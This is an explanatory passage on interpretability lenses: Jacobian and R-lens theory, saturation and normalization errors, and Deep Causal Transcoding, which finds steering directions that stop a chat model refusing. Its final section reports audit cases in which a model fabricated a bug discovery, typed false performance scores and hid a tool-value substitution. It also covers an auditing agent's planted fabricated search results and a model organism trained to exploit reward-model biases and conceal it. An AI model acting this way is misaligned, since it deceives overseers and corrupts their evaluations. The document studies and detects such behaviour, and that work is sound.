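A positive exponent means the disturbance grows, and a negative one means it shrinks. In a transformer, the steps are the layers between the activation and the output. For example, a disturbance that grows to about 2.7 times its original length over 20 layers has an exponent of 0.05. The usual definition takes the limit of infinitely many steps, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so Ostrow and colleagues use the finite-time version. The response magnitude is then the average of e^(Tχ) over contexts and lags, where T is the number of steps and χ is the exponent.

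In a simplified model, each Jacobian is the sum of a part shared by all contexts and a part specific to its context. Each shared channel grows or shrinks at a fixed rate across layers and across token positions, and its response can also rotate from one position to the next. Averaging over lags preserves the channels that change slowly and suppresses those that fade or rotate quickly.

Averaging shrinks the context-specific parts if their responses to the same push are unrelated across contexts. Suppose these parts start out no larger than the strongest shared channel, and their responses in different contexts overlap by at most a fraction η. Their average is then at most √η times as strong as that channel, or at most a tenth as strong if η is 0.01. This explains how averaging could isolate a general disposition to say a word, but the argument assumes that the shared channels exist.

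### Variance is a separate matter

None of the three factors depends on how much the model's activations actually vary along a direction. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging can therefore explain almost none of the activation variance or almost all of it. Their proof uses a two-dimensional example, with

K(c, τ) = s × [[1, 0], [0, ξ(−1)^τ]]

where s is a positive number and ξ is 1 in half the contexts and −1 in the other half. The response along the first coordinate is always the same. Along the second, it changes sign between contexts and from one lag to the next, so the average Jacobian is s × [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. Every J-lens vector then lies along the first coordinate.

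Now let the activations have variance β along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the two. The first coordinate's share of the variance is

β / (1 + β)

This share is about 1% when β = 0.01 and about 99% when β = 100, but the Jacobians and their average are the same in both cases.

This result shows that the J-space can matter causally while accounting for only a small share of the variance. But it doesn't explain why the measured share is small, because the theory is equally compatible with a large one.

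The response magnitude, like a single gradient, depends on the scale of the coordinates, so rescaling them can change a direction's share of the variance and its rank among the singular directions.

Variance and influence are also mismatched in a real model, GPT-2 small, where two directions hold 90% of the variance at the final layer. Quemy pushed the activations at that layer by 5% of their typical length and measured the KL divergence of the output. Pushes along the eight directions with the most variance changed the output by an average of 0.12 nats, compared with 0.56 for random directions and 6.0 for the eight directions chosen for their effect on next-token probabilities.

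This doesn't happen in every model. In Pythia-70m and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the final-layer variance is much more spread out, and choosing directions by variance or by their effect on the logits gives roughly the same subspace. These experiments also concern the last layer, where only the normalization and unembedding remain, so they don't test averaging Jacobians over many layers.

### Tests on a hidden Markov model

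To test whether the three factors predict what the lens finds, Ostrow and colleagues built a task in which they could vary each factor almost independently. The task is a hidden Markov model, a random process whose underlying states are only partly visible. It has three hidden states, each at one of eight places on a ring. At each step, each state either continues its regular movement, with a small random shift, or jumps to a random place. The probability that it doesn't jump is its persistence. About one token in five shows where all three states are, and the rest are blank. To predict the next token, a model has to retain the last places shown and estimate how far the states have moved since.

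The best possible predictor is a Bayes filter, which calculates the probability of each place from the tokens so far. A token that shows the places replaces the filter's previous estimate. Over a run of blank tokens, the estimate moves round the ring and fades. The predicted singular value for each hidden state is

αr / |1 − re^(iθ)|

Here α is the fraction of the estimate that remains after one step, r is α times the probability that the next token is blank, and θ is the angle the state moves per step. The denominator is 1 − r for a state that doesn't move and 1 + r for one that moves halfway around the ring at every step. The singular value therefore gets smaller as the state moves farther per step, up to half a turn.

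Varying context coherence required a different version of the task, in which each hidden state has only two values. Every token also carries a key, which determines whether the next token shows the true value or the opposite one. A model can always recover the true value by using the key.

The researchers trained eight two-layer transformers on each version of these tasks until the models predicted the next token as well as the Bayes filter. They compared the lens's singular directions with the directions that represent each hidden state. For the transformers, the researchers predicted only the order of the directions, because the lens measures effects on logits in the transformers but on probabilities in the filter.

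| Factor | What differed between the three states | Predicted value of the factor | Order of the states in the transformers' lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response magnitude | Persistence of 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95 | 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 | As predicted in every model |
| Lag coherence | Movement of 0, 2 or 4 places per step | 1, 0.35, 0.24 | As predicted, except in one model after the first layer |
| Context coherence | Opposite value shown 0%, 12.5% or 50% of the time | 1, 0.75, 0 | As predicted, but with more noise |

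The last state in the table is another case of the cancellation described at the start of the section. When half the tokens show the opposite value, the shown value has a positive effect on the filter's prediction in half the contexts and a negative effect in the other half. These effects cancel in the average, so the filter's lens gives this state no weight, even though the filter can't predict well without it.

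In the transformers, the context coherence of this state was much higher than zero. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may favour information that works the same way in every context. A simpler explanation for activations after the first layer is that attention can read the key in the previous token and restore the true value, after which the state affects the output consistently. This can't explain the high coherence in the token embeddings, since attention hasn't yet acted there. But the shown value there is unrelated to the true one, so the method used to find the state's direction has little information to use.

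A final test measured the persistence at which one state overtakes another in the lens. The researchers varied the persistence of a still state and fixed that of a moving state at 0.95. If the moving state makes a quarter turn at each step, the formula predicts that the still state overtakes it at a persistence of only about 0.65. The Bayes filter matched the predicted crossing points at all four speeds tested. In 220 transformers, the crossings differed from the predictions by up to about 0.07.

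The filter results are mainly a check on the algebra, because the formulas come from the filter itself. The transformer results are better evidence, since training could have produced networks in which the states ranked differently. But the networks are tiny, and each version of the task varies mainly one factor, while all three factors would vary together in a language model. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the theory only on toy models. The tests don't show that the directions with the largest product in a language model are the ones that represent concepts.

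### Lenses for faster-changing information

Ostrow and colleagues also propose a family of lenses for information that changes from one token to the next. Instead of giving every lag the same weight, each lens multiplies K(c, τ) by

e^(−iωτ)

before averaging, where ω is a chosen frequency. When ω is 0, every weight is 1 and the result is the ordinary lens. When ω is π, the weights alternate between −1 and 1. Suppose a push changes a number in the output by 2, −2, 2 and −2 at the next four positions. The ordinary average is 0, but the alternating weights make all four terms −2, so the response survives. Frequencies in between use complex weights, which amount to one average with cosine weights and another with sine weights.

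In the hidden Markov task, each hidden state had the largest weight in the lens whose frequency best matched its movement around the ring. This result comes from a single training run. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that higher frequencies could isolate syntax. They also suggest looking for context-specific information in directions with low context coherence.

Syntax may be harder to isolate than the hidden states, because it doesn't repeat at fixed intervals. A noun may follow "the" immediately or come after several adjectives. The response to a push would then peak after different numbers of tokens in different texts, and averaging over contexts could cancel much of it. Averaging separately over groups of similar contexts might preserve more of the response.

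### The least-squares account

Yan and colleagues base their comparison of the lens with the best linear fit, W*, on Stein's lemma. Let x be a number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance s², and let f be a smooth function that doesn't grow too quickly. The lemma states that

E[f′(x)] = Cov(f(x), x) / s²

The left side is the average derivative of f. The right side is the slope of the least-squares line for predicting f(x) from x. If p is the probability density of x, integration by parts gives

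E[f′(x)] = −∫ f(x)p′(x) dx

For a Gaussian, p′(x) = −p(x)(x − m)/s². Substituting this turns the right side into the average of f(x)(x − m), divided by s², which is the covariance divided by the variance. The same steps in many dimensions give

E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h)Σ⁻¹

where J_f(h) is the Jacobian of f at the activation h, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The right side is W*.

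The Gaussian assumption matters even in one dimension. The function f(x) = x³ has derivative 3x². If x is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both 3. If x is instead −1 or 1 with equal probability, its mean and variance are unchanged and the derivative is 3 at both points, but the least-squares slope is 1 because the fitted line passes through (−1, −1) and (1, 1).

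Yan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and derive an exact formula for the difference between the average Jacobian and W*. The difference depends on how the output varies with the activations' departures from a Gaussian distribution. On Qwen3-8B, they found that both this difference and the error from nonlinearity shrank towards the output. They use this to explain the lens's poor readouts in early layers. But the errors would probably shrink even if something else caused the poor readouts, since fewer layers remain and the rest of the model becomes closer to the identity.

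Another weakness of their estimate of the total error is that it adds two quantities with different units, the squared error in the output and the squared difference between two matrices. To make them comparable, one would first have to multiply the difference between the matrices by the variation in the activations.

Ostrow and colleagues reject the Gaussian assumption because of a few very large activation values. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured their effect in the middle layers of ten models, where between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. A Gaussian can also have much more variance in one direction than in others, so the better evidence against the assumption is that a few positions can produce nearly all of this variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position of each text reduced the direction's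 share from 97% to 3%. Leaving out early positions, as some versions of the lens do, might therefore make the assumption more reasonable for that model. It would help less with Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share remained at 99.7%.

The least-squares account also conflicts with Neel Nanda's argument for using derivatives. In the earlier example of a switch that turns "spider" into "eight", regression and the average derivative disagreed because no activation fell near the point where the switch turns on. If the activations were Gaussian, some would fall there, and the steep response would raise the average derivative to match the regression slope. The Jacobian lens would then add "eight" to a spider activation, just as regression does. Any advantage that derivatives have over regression must therefore come from cases where Stein's lemma does not apply. Fitting W* directly and comparing its readouts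 with the Jacobian lens's on the same prompts would show how large that advantage is.

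## Where first-order approximation fails, and attempted repairs

Averaging derivatives over contexts can lose an effect that differs between them, but a derivative can miss an effect even in a single context because it describes only tiny changes. Steering, ablation and coordinate swaps make large changes. A readout also involves a large change, since a lens score estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero. The size of the error depends on how the later layers process the activation.

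### Saturation and thresholds

Suppose that a and b are two separate signs that a text is in French. A later part of the model adds them up but never outputs more than 1:

output = min(1, a + b)

Suppose the output is a + b, capped at 1. With a = 2 and b = 0, the output is 1. Changing a slightly leaves the sum above 1, so the derivative with respect to a is zero, and the first-order approximation predicts that removing a does nothing. But removing a lowers the output from 1 to 0. This error, known as saturation, occurs when an input is so large that small changes to it don't affect the output, even though removing it would.

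Now suppose that the later part responds only when both signs are present:

output = max(0, a + b − 1.5)

With a = 1 and b = 0, the sum is 0.5 short of the threshold. The output and its derivative with respect to b are both 0, but raising b to 1 raises the output to 0.5. A researcher who ranked directions by their derivatives would overlook b here and a in the previous example.

Derivatives can also overestimate an effect. If b is 0.6 in the threshold example, the output is 0.1 and its derivative with respect to b is 1. The first-order approximation predicts that removing b lowers the output by 0.6, but the output can fall by only 0.1 before it reaches zero.

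Averaging the derivative over many texts partly helps with saturation, because the sum is below the limit of 1 in some of them. If it is below 1 in half the texts, the average derivative with respect to a is 0.5. For an activation with a = 2, the average predicts that removing a lowers the output by 1, which is correct only by coincidence. If the sum is below 1 in 90% of the texts, the predicted drop is 1.8 instead of 1.

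### Attention patterns

Attention weights come from a softmax, which saturates when one position's score is far above the others. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first scores 10 higher than the second. The first then gets a weight of 0.99995, and the derivative of this weight with respect to the score difference is only 0.000045. If an edit changes the difference from 10 to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, whereas the first-order approximation predicts a fall of 0.0005.

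The attention softmax is one of two sources of error that Kramár and colleagues identified in attribution patching in 2024. It affects estimates for queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products determine a head's attention scores. For these vectors, they recomputed the attention weights exactly and used the gradient only to estimate how the new weights affect the output. This removes the error from the softmax but leaves any errors from later layers.

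The other cause is cancellation between routes through the model within a single prompt. For example, suppose a component directly raises the output by 1, and the first-order estimate of its effect through a later layer is −1, so the estimated total is zero. If the later layer saturates and the true indirect effect is only −0.6, the component actually raises the output by 0.4, but attribution patching misses it.

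To catch such components, Kramár and colleagues repeated the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaged the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the later layer leaves the direct effect of 1, so the method flags the component. The extra passes make the method slower, and it can also flag components whose effects actually cancel. The Jacobian lens can't use the same approach, because taking absolute values would hide whether a word becomes more or less likely.

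Gurnee and colleagues report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that holding the attention weights fixed when computing the lens doesn't change their qualitative results. This comparison covers only how the attention weights respond to tiny changes, so it doesn't show that changes in attention matter little under large edits. A saturated head would barely respond to tiny changes, so both versions of the lens would agree even if a large edit made the head attend somewhere else.

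### Normalization

Normalization divides a vector by its overall size, so removing one part of the vector makes the other parts larger. As a simplified example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 4), which normalizes to (0, 1), so the first normalized coordinate falls by 0.6 and the second rises by 0.2. The derivative at (3, 4) instead predicts a fall of 0.38 and a rise of 0.29.

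The consequences are worse for a method that multiplies the Jacobian by the whole activation, as the lens does. Each attention or MLP step reads a normalized copy of the residual stream and adds its output F back:

h′ = h + F(norm(h))

Making h slightly longer without changing its direction leaves norm(h) the same, so F doesn't change either. The Jacobian of this step, multiplied by h, is therefore just h. A derivative computed on the text that produced h thus omits everything the next step does in response to h. Later steps can still contribute, because by then the residual stream no longer points along h. Averaging over texts reduces the problem because activations in other texts point in other directions, but the problem remains for the component that all the activations share.

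This may partly explain why Nanda found attribution patching much less accurate for the whole residual stream than for the output of one head. Replacing the whole stream can change the residual vector's direction and size considerably, while replacing one head's output usually changes only a small part of it.

### Many layers and abrupt switches

Backpropagation multiplies the layers' Jacobians exactly, so depth alone doesn't make a derivative less accurate for tiny changes. For larger changes, each layer's linear approximation may be slightly wrong, and these errors can compound. Over 30 layers, the final estimate would be 21% of the true value if each layer understated the response by 5%, and more than four times the true value if each overstated it by 5%. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel.

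A derivative taken from an early layer passes through more computation that varies from text to text, which makes the average noisier. Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise, but not the errors that large changes cause.

The response to a large change can be abrupt. When Gurnee and colleagues blended two countries' embeddings, from about 38% of the model's depth onward the activation jumped from one country to the other instead of shifting smoothly.

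If w is the second country's share of the blend, a curve with this general shape is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(w − 0.5)))

where s is close to 0 when the activation represents the first country and close to 1 when it represents the second. The number 20, which sets how abrupt the jump is, is chosen only for illustration. At w = 0, the slope is 0.0009, so the first-order prediction is that replacing the first country completely raises s by about 0.001. In fact, s rises by almost 1. At w = 1, the slope is equally small, and the derivative would be just as misleading about a change back to the first country. At the midpoint, the slope is 5, so the derivative predicts that the remaining half of the change raises s by 2.5, when it can rise by only 0.5.

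This is an inference from the shape of the response, not a result of the experiment. If it is right, a derivative from the early layers passes through the switch, while a derivative from a later layer starts after the country has been determined. The switch could then contribute to the poor readouts in the first third of the model, though those layers might also contain little that can be named with a token. The R-lens, a modified version of the Jacobian lens, provides some evidence on this question.

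### The rules of the R-lens

The R-lens borrows from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a neural network's output. The technique works backwards from an output score, dividing it among the inputs to each layer so that the total stays the same. Relevance patching uses the resulting coefficients in place of the gradients in attribution patching. The R-lens uses such coefficients in place of the derivatives that the Jacobian lens averages.

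It changes three steps of the backward pass:

- **Normalization rule.** Treat the number that divides the vector as a constant. In the example with (3, 4), removing the first coordinate then gives a predicted fall of 0.6, which is correct, and no change in the second coordinate, which is wrong.
- **Identity rule.** Treat the sigmoid factor in Swish (also called SiLU) as a constant, as in the earlier Swish example.
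- **Half rule.** These MLPs multiply two branches together. Give each branch half of the usual gradient.

The half rule prevents double counting. Suppose one MLP unit outputs SiLU(g) · u, with g = 2 and u = 3. Since sigmoid(2) is about 0.88, the output is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Multiplying each input by its ordinary derivative gives 6.54 for g and 5.28 for u, or about 11.8 in total, more than twice the output. With the identity and half rules, each input gets 2.64, and the two add up to 5.28.

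According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of lenses for eight open models, the changes to the backward pass leave the forward pass unchanged and add negligible computation. Both lenses for each model use the same 25 prompts and stop at the second-to-last layer, so any difference between their readouts comes from these changes.

The rules fix some of the errors described above but not others. When applied to min(1, a + b) as a whole, such a rule uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. At a = 2, the ratio is ½, and multiplying it by a gives 1, the correct effect of removing a. For max(0, a + b − 1.5), both the ratio and the slope are 0 below the threshold, so the rule still misses the effect of raising b.

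The identity rule helps a little more with SiLU, which is smoother. At x = −2, SiLU's slope is about −0.09, so the derivative predicts that raising x to 2 lowers the output by 0.36. The rule instead uses sigmoid(−2), about 0.12, and predicts a rise of 0.48, which has the right sign but is only about a quarter of the true rise of 2.

None of the three rules applies to attention. The R-lens differentiates through the attention weights in the ordinary way, including the normalization of queries and keys, so a saturated head causes the same error as before.

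### What the R-lens finds in early layers

The R-lens's developers tested it on prompts like those used for the original lens, covering chained facts, multilingual questions, associations, typos and rhymes. They measured how often the intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens at each layer, then averaged this rate over layers. The original test counted a concept as found if it appeared at any single layer, whereas a lens scores higher on this test if the concept appears at many layers.

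By this measure, the R-lens did better than the Jacobian lens on all but two of the models, both over the first half of the layers and over all layers. The exceptions were the smallest ordinary model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model. A mixture-of-experts model has many MLPs in each layer, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The largest improvement was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion for each token.

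Individual prompts show how much earlier a concept can appear:

| Text and position | Concept | R-lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", at "sushi" | Japan | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", at "Jordan" | basketball | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| A sentence containing the typo "aganst", at the typo | against | Ranked first at layer 4 | Never appears there |
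| A text containing "Verona", at "Verona" | Italy | Ranked first around layer 5 | Ranked below 1,000th |

The early readouts also contained far fewer meaningless tokens, such as runs of asterisks and fragments of unrelated words. Even when they did not show the intermediate concept, they often showed the current word or something close to it, such as "fifth" at the word "fourth".

The developers conclude that the early layers contain concepts that tokens can name, and that the Jacobian lens fails to find them. The readouts are good evidence that the information is present. But "sushi" is associated with "Japan" in most texts, whatever the question, so its appearance at layer 2 doesn't show that the model has started working out which capital to name. The association may already be in the word's embedding or come from routine processing in the first few layers.

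An ablation test is more relevant to whether the model uses these directions. On 30 chained-fact questions, the developers removed the intermediate concept's direction at the second-to-last prompt token, either in the first half of the layers or in all of them. They sampled eight answers to each question before and after the ablation and had another language model grade them. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the Jacobian lens or logit lens direction. The two smaller mixture-of-experts models were exceptions when the ablation covered only the first half of the layers.

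The drop may be larger because the R-lens direction is closer to the one the model uses for the concept, or because the activation has a larger component along it, so the ablation removes more of the activation in general. Removing the same amount along unrelated directions would help distinguish these explanations, as would swaps that have to produce a specific new answer.

The lenses differed less on other measurements. On Qwen3.6-27B, the next MLP amplified both sets of directions about equally. However, the similarity patterns that divide the model into ranges of layers showed two or three bands with the R-lens, compared with four or five with the Jacobian lens. The boundaries between ranges therefore depend partly on the lens, which is a reason to be cautious about treating them as facts about the model.

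The trend with model size is also hard to interpret, because two of the mixture-of-experts models used extra settings. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the published R-lenses hold the routing between experts fixed and multiply the gradient through the shared expert, which processes every token, by 4. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* states that these settings were the best-reading of several tried. The factor of 4 has no basis in relevance propagation and breaks its rule that total relevance stays the same. The tuning may account for some of DeepSeek's large improvement, but it isn't necessary for an improvement, since Qwen3.5-122B-A10B improved with only the three basic rules. It also didn't produce an improvement in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the smallest mixture-of-experts model.

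### Credit is not a derivative

A derivative gives the rate at which the output changes with the input, whereas the R-lens's coefficients divide up credit for the output. In the example with g = 2 and u = 3, raising u by 0.1 raises the unit's output by 0.176, but the R-lens's coefficient for u predicts an increase of 0.088. The half rule makes the estimate worse for tiny changes by design.

Two methods can both account for the full output and still divide the credit differently. Golden's detached Jacobian holds SiLU(g) fixed, so u gets all 5.28 and g gets nothing, while the R-lens assigns 2.64 to each. Since g and u read the activation along different directions, the two methods attribute the output to different directions. Equal shares may be a reasonable default, but only experiments can show whether they suit a particular model.

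The result can also depend on how a network carries out a calculation. For positive inputs, a single unit could compute min(1, z), or two units could compute the same function as

max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1)

At z = 2, applying the ratio rule to the whole function gives a coefficient of ½. In the second version, both units are above their thresholds and have a coefficient of 1, so the total is 1 − 1 = 0. The two versions give the same output for every positive input, but their coefficients differ. The derivative is 0 in both because it depends only on the function, not on how the units are arranged. This property is called implementation invariance, and relevance rules lack it.

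This is a bigger problem for comparisons between models, where different readouts could come from different layouts, than for studies of one model, where the layout is fixed and the rules always give the same answer. The dependence on layout also means that the R-lens repairs saturation only when a single operation causes it. In the two-unit version, it would miss the effect of removing *a*, just as the Jacobian does.

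Averaging weakens the formal argument further. The credit is guaranteed to add up to the output only at the activation used to compute the coefficients, but the R-lens averages coefficients from many texts and applies them to a new activation. The case for the R-lens therefore rests on its readouts and ablations rather than on the theory that led to it.

### Leaving out bad derivatives

Both lenses give every source position equal weight in the average, so a few positions with very noisy gradients can distort it. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, announced the J++ lens, which tries to identify such positions and leave them out. At each layer, it sorts activations into clusters of similar ones and computes a separate average Jacobian J_c for each cluster. It then combines them using learned weights w_c:

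J = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w_nJ_n

In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that produce poor readouts. Suppose three equally large clusters give derivatives of 1, 1.2 and 40 for the same pair of coordinates. The plain average is about 14, which is not close to any of them. Discarding the third cluster gives an average of 1.1.

The J++ lens also uses the backward pass of the R-lens and removes irrelevant tokens from the finished readouts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that across their evaluations it found the intermediate variables in the model's reasoning more reliably than either the Jacobian lens or the R-lens. They give no figures, and their announcement appears in a newsletter whose contents are meant to be treated like preliminary results at a lab meeting. Because the J++ lens combines three changes, the overall result also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the clusters.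 For instance, removing irrelevant tokens could move the right concept up the list without improving the directions.

A Jacobian's size may be a poor guide to how noisy it is. Gurnee and colleagues saw no improvement from leaving out unusually large Jacobians, and Yan and colleagues got better readouts by keeping only the largest. Clusters could be a better guide than size because they group activations by content or type of position, so the weights can depend on how useful each group's readouts are.

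The J++ lens reduces several Jacobians to a single matrix per layer. It can therefore directly replace the ordinary lens, but it applies the same linear approximation to every activation, including those in the discarded clusters. If a is above its limit in one cluster and below it in another, no single slope is right for both. A lens that applied a separate matrix to each cluster could give each a different slope, but it would lose some of the benefit of averaging because its readouts would depend more on how the model uses a concept in each cluster's type of text.

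Learned weights also introduce a training signal, which the original lens does not have, so evaluators need prompts other than those used to choose the weights. A common benchmark would make lenses easier to compare. In *the logit lens zoo*, mischief (2026) recommends WorkspaceBench as a guide to the tasks such lenses should perform well on.

### More terms, or smaller steps

Another approach keeps more terms of the Taylor series. A function's k-jet at a point is its Taylor polynomial up to order k, so a first-order approximation is a 1-jet. A jet expansion applies these polynomials to the layers of a residual network and writes the output as a sum of terms for different paths through the layers, plus a remainder. The terms can include products of activations, so they can represent interactions that a Jacobian can't.

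A second-order term is enough for products. In the product example from the first section, it adds 1, raising the prediction from 5 to the true value of 6. But higher-order terms don't help with saturation and threshold in their simplest form, because both functions are flat around the starting point and all their derivatives there are zero.

Smooth functions can cause a different problem, where extra terms make the prediction worse. The sigmoid has the following series around zero:

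sigmoid(x) = 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480 − …

At x = 4, the sigmoid function equals 0.98. Its Taylor series around 0 gives 1.5 if stopped at the first-order term, 0.17 at the third, and 2.3 at the fifth. The series converges only when x is between −π and π, so adding more terms at x = 4 increases the error.

Taking smaller steps is more reliable. For any path from one activation to another, the average derivative along the path, multiplied by the total step, gives the exact change in the output. In the saturation example, as a falls from 2 to 0, the slope is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the step of −2 gives the correct change of −1. In the threshold example, the average slope as b rises from 0 to 1 is also ½, which gives the correct rise of 0.5.

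This is why the improved forms of attribution patching compute gradients at several blends of the two inputs, or divide the step into pieces. They need enough points to catch abrupt changes. In the blended-country example, the slopes at both ends of the path would be near zero, so averaging only those two would miss the switch.

The approach also needs a defined endpoint. Attribution patching has one because it compares two prompts, but the Jacobian lens does not specify what should replace the activation h. A straight path from h to zero would match the meaning of a lens score, but normalization makes this path a bad choice. The next layer receives the same normalized vector until h has almost vanished, so nearly all the change in its input occurs at the very end of the path. A path to the average activation, or to an activation from another prompt, would avoid this problem, but the readout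 would then depend on the researcher's choice of comparison.

### Deep Causal Transcoding

*Deep Causal Transcoding* (Mack, 2024) uses larger pushes to search for directions that have strong effects. The aim is to find steering vectors for behaviours that a model rarely shows, without specifying the behaviours in advance. Let θ be a vector added to the activations at one layer, and let Δ(θ) be the resulting change in the activations about ten layers later, averaged over token positions and a small set of prompts. Mack approximates this function with a much simpler network:

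Δ(Rθ) ≈ α₁φ(v₁ · θ)u₁ + α₂φ(v₂ · θ)u₂ + …

Each term describes how a push along an input direction v changes the later layer along an output direction u, using a strength α and a nonlinear function φ. The vectors θ, u and v have length 1, and R is the size of the push.

If φ(x) = x, the approximation is linear, and fitting it amounts to taking the singular value decomposition of the average Jacobian. This decomposition always returns perpendicular directions, but the directions the model uses may not be perpendicular. Suppose that (1, 0) affects one feature of the later layer and (0.6, 0.8) affects another, unrelated feature equally strongly. The decomposition instead returns (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), which are their sum and difference, scaled to length 1. It also can't return more directions than the residual stream has dimensions, although a model may use many more.

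Second derivatives can help separate such directions. The Jacobian is a table with two indices, one for the output and one for the input, and different sets of directions can produce the same table. The table of second derivatives has three indices, and generally only one set of directions fits it if the directions aren't too similar. The version with φ(x) = x² fits this table. Mack uses an algorithm that is fast enough for real models, but its guarantee covers far fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions.

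The third version uses φ(x) = eˣ − 1, which has derivatives of every order. To fit it, one would minimize

(1/1!)‖R T₁ − S₁‖² + (1/2!)‖R² T₂ − S₂‖² + (1/3!)‖R³ T₃ − S₃‖² + …

where T_k contains the k-th derivatives of Δ at zero and S_k those of the approximation. A small R makes the Jacobian dominate, while a large one gives more weight to the noisier high-order terms. Mack sets R so that the nonlinear part of the response is substantial.

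The algorithm doesn't have to compute all these derivatives. Mack proves that, if the Taylor series converges for pushes of size R, minimizing this sum is equivalent to finding directions v with a large effect Δ(Rv) along u, with a penalty for pairs that are too similar. The algorithm therefore pushes the activation by Rv, runs the model, and uses the gradient at the pushed activation to improve v, repeating this about ten times.

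That makes the method useful for thresholds. In the earlier example, the derivative with respect to b is 0 at b = 0 but 1 after a push to b = 1. The proof doesn't cover a function with a sharp corner, whose Taylor series around the starting point is zero. The algorithm can still find an effect there because it runs the model with the push in place instead of relying on the series.

Mack compared the versions by how well the best direction from each made a chat model stop refusing requests, including requests not used in the fitting. The exponential version did best at every sample size, and the quadratic version did better than the linear ones. Surprisingly, a rough approximation to the Jacobian, based on a random projection, worked better than the exact Jacobian. Mack takes this as a sign that requiring the directions to be perpendicular hurts performance.

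The exponential version doesn't take much more computation than the Jacobian. In the test model, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, a full Jacobian takes 4,096 backward passes per prompt, while fitting 512 directions over ten rounds takes 5,120.

The method finds directions without linking them to particular tokens, and it does not decode the activations a model ordinarily produces, so it does not replace a lens. Mack explicitly looks for directions along which a push has an effect, whether or not they explain the model's normal behaviour. The method averages effects over prompts, so responses in different contexts can still cancel. The results also depend on the push size R, and a single size may fall short of some thresholds and go far past others.

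Another result suggests that saturation may affect how models represent concepts. About 240 of the 512 directions stopped the model from refusing when Mack added them to its activations, though their average absolute cosine similarity was only 0.36. Removing any one of these directions had little effect on refusals, but removing their average had a larger effect. Similarly, if a and b are both 1, removing either one leaves min(1, a + b) at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. If several directions can each produce a concept's effect, a method that finds one vector per word will tend to underestimate the concept's importance in ablation experiments.

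## Using the readouts to check a model for unstated reasoning

When a model does something strange, its written reasoning may not explain why. A readout could suggest a new explanation or provide evidence for one already proposed. It doesn't need to be as reliable for suggesting explanations, because an investigator can check a wrong one and drop it. To confirm an explanation, the investigator has to know how often the same words appear in the readout when the explanation is false, or change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

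In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda expects the Jacobian lens to be useful mainly for suggesting explanations. He expects many false positives and doesn't think the lens will reliably flag everything important, though he adds that almost no existing interpretability technique would meet that standard.

### Fabricated search results and other audits

Gurnee and colleagues describe the best example of a useful suggestion, which comes from an audit of Claude Opus 4.5. An auditing agent told the model to search for whatever it was curious about. The model looked up recent interpretability research, and the agent returned fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored these results in its reply and described research progress that it had made up.

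At a position inside the search results, the readout consisted mostly of words such as "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which suggests that the model interpreted the results as a prompt injection (text planted to manipulate a model). Someone who saw only the reply might instead suspect that the model was protecting its developer. When the user asked whether the model had seen the results, the readout at the question mark contained "transparency", "honest" and "disclosure".

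Nanda was very impressed by this case because the prompt-injection explanation would not have occurred to him on first reading. The explanation is unconfirmed, however, since the model could have recognized the results as fake but left them out for another reason. One test would be to ablate the directions for "fake" and "injection" and see whether the model then discusses the results.

Gurnee and colleagues also read four transcripts from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code, so it planned to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the plan changed, and "fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another transcript, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the readouts included "manipulation"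 as it typed the false values.

In a third transcript, a tool returned a wrong value, and the model substituted the correct one without saying so. "Hiding" appeared in the readout at the tool call, before the tool had returned the wrong value. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. An investigator who overlooked the timing could easily misread the word as evidence that the model planned to conceal the substitution.

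All four transcripts already contained questionable behaviour, so they can't show how often such words appear in harmless transcripts. Nanda suspects that a monitor for hidden deception would raise many false alarms. The lens itself could cause some of them. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, notes that the lens's average includes noisy Jacobians and others that point to tokens the activation doesn't represent.

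### Models trained to have hidden objectives

Researchers can test a method against a known answer by training a model, called a model organism, to have a particular hidden behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues used one that Marks and colleagues had trained to believe that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, have certain exploitable biases. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to satisfy these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

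Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens at the start of the model's responses to three kinds of prompt: neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", prompts that touched on a bias, and prompts that asked the model about itself. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 tokens for all three kinds. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, or when they applied the logit lens to the model with the objective.

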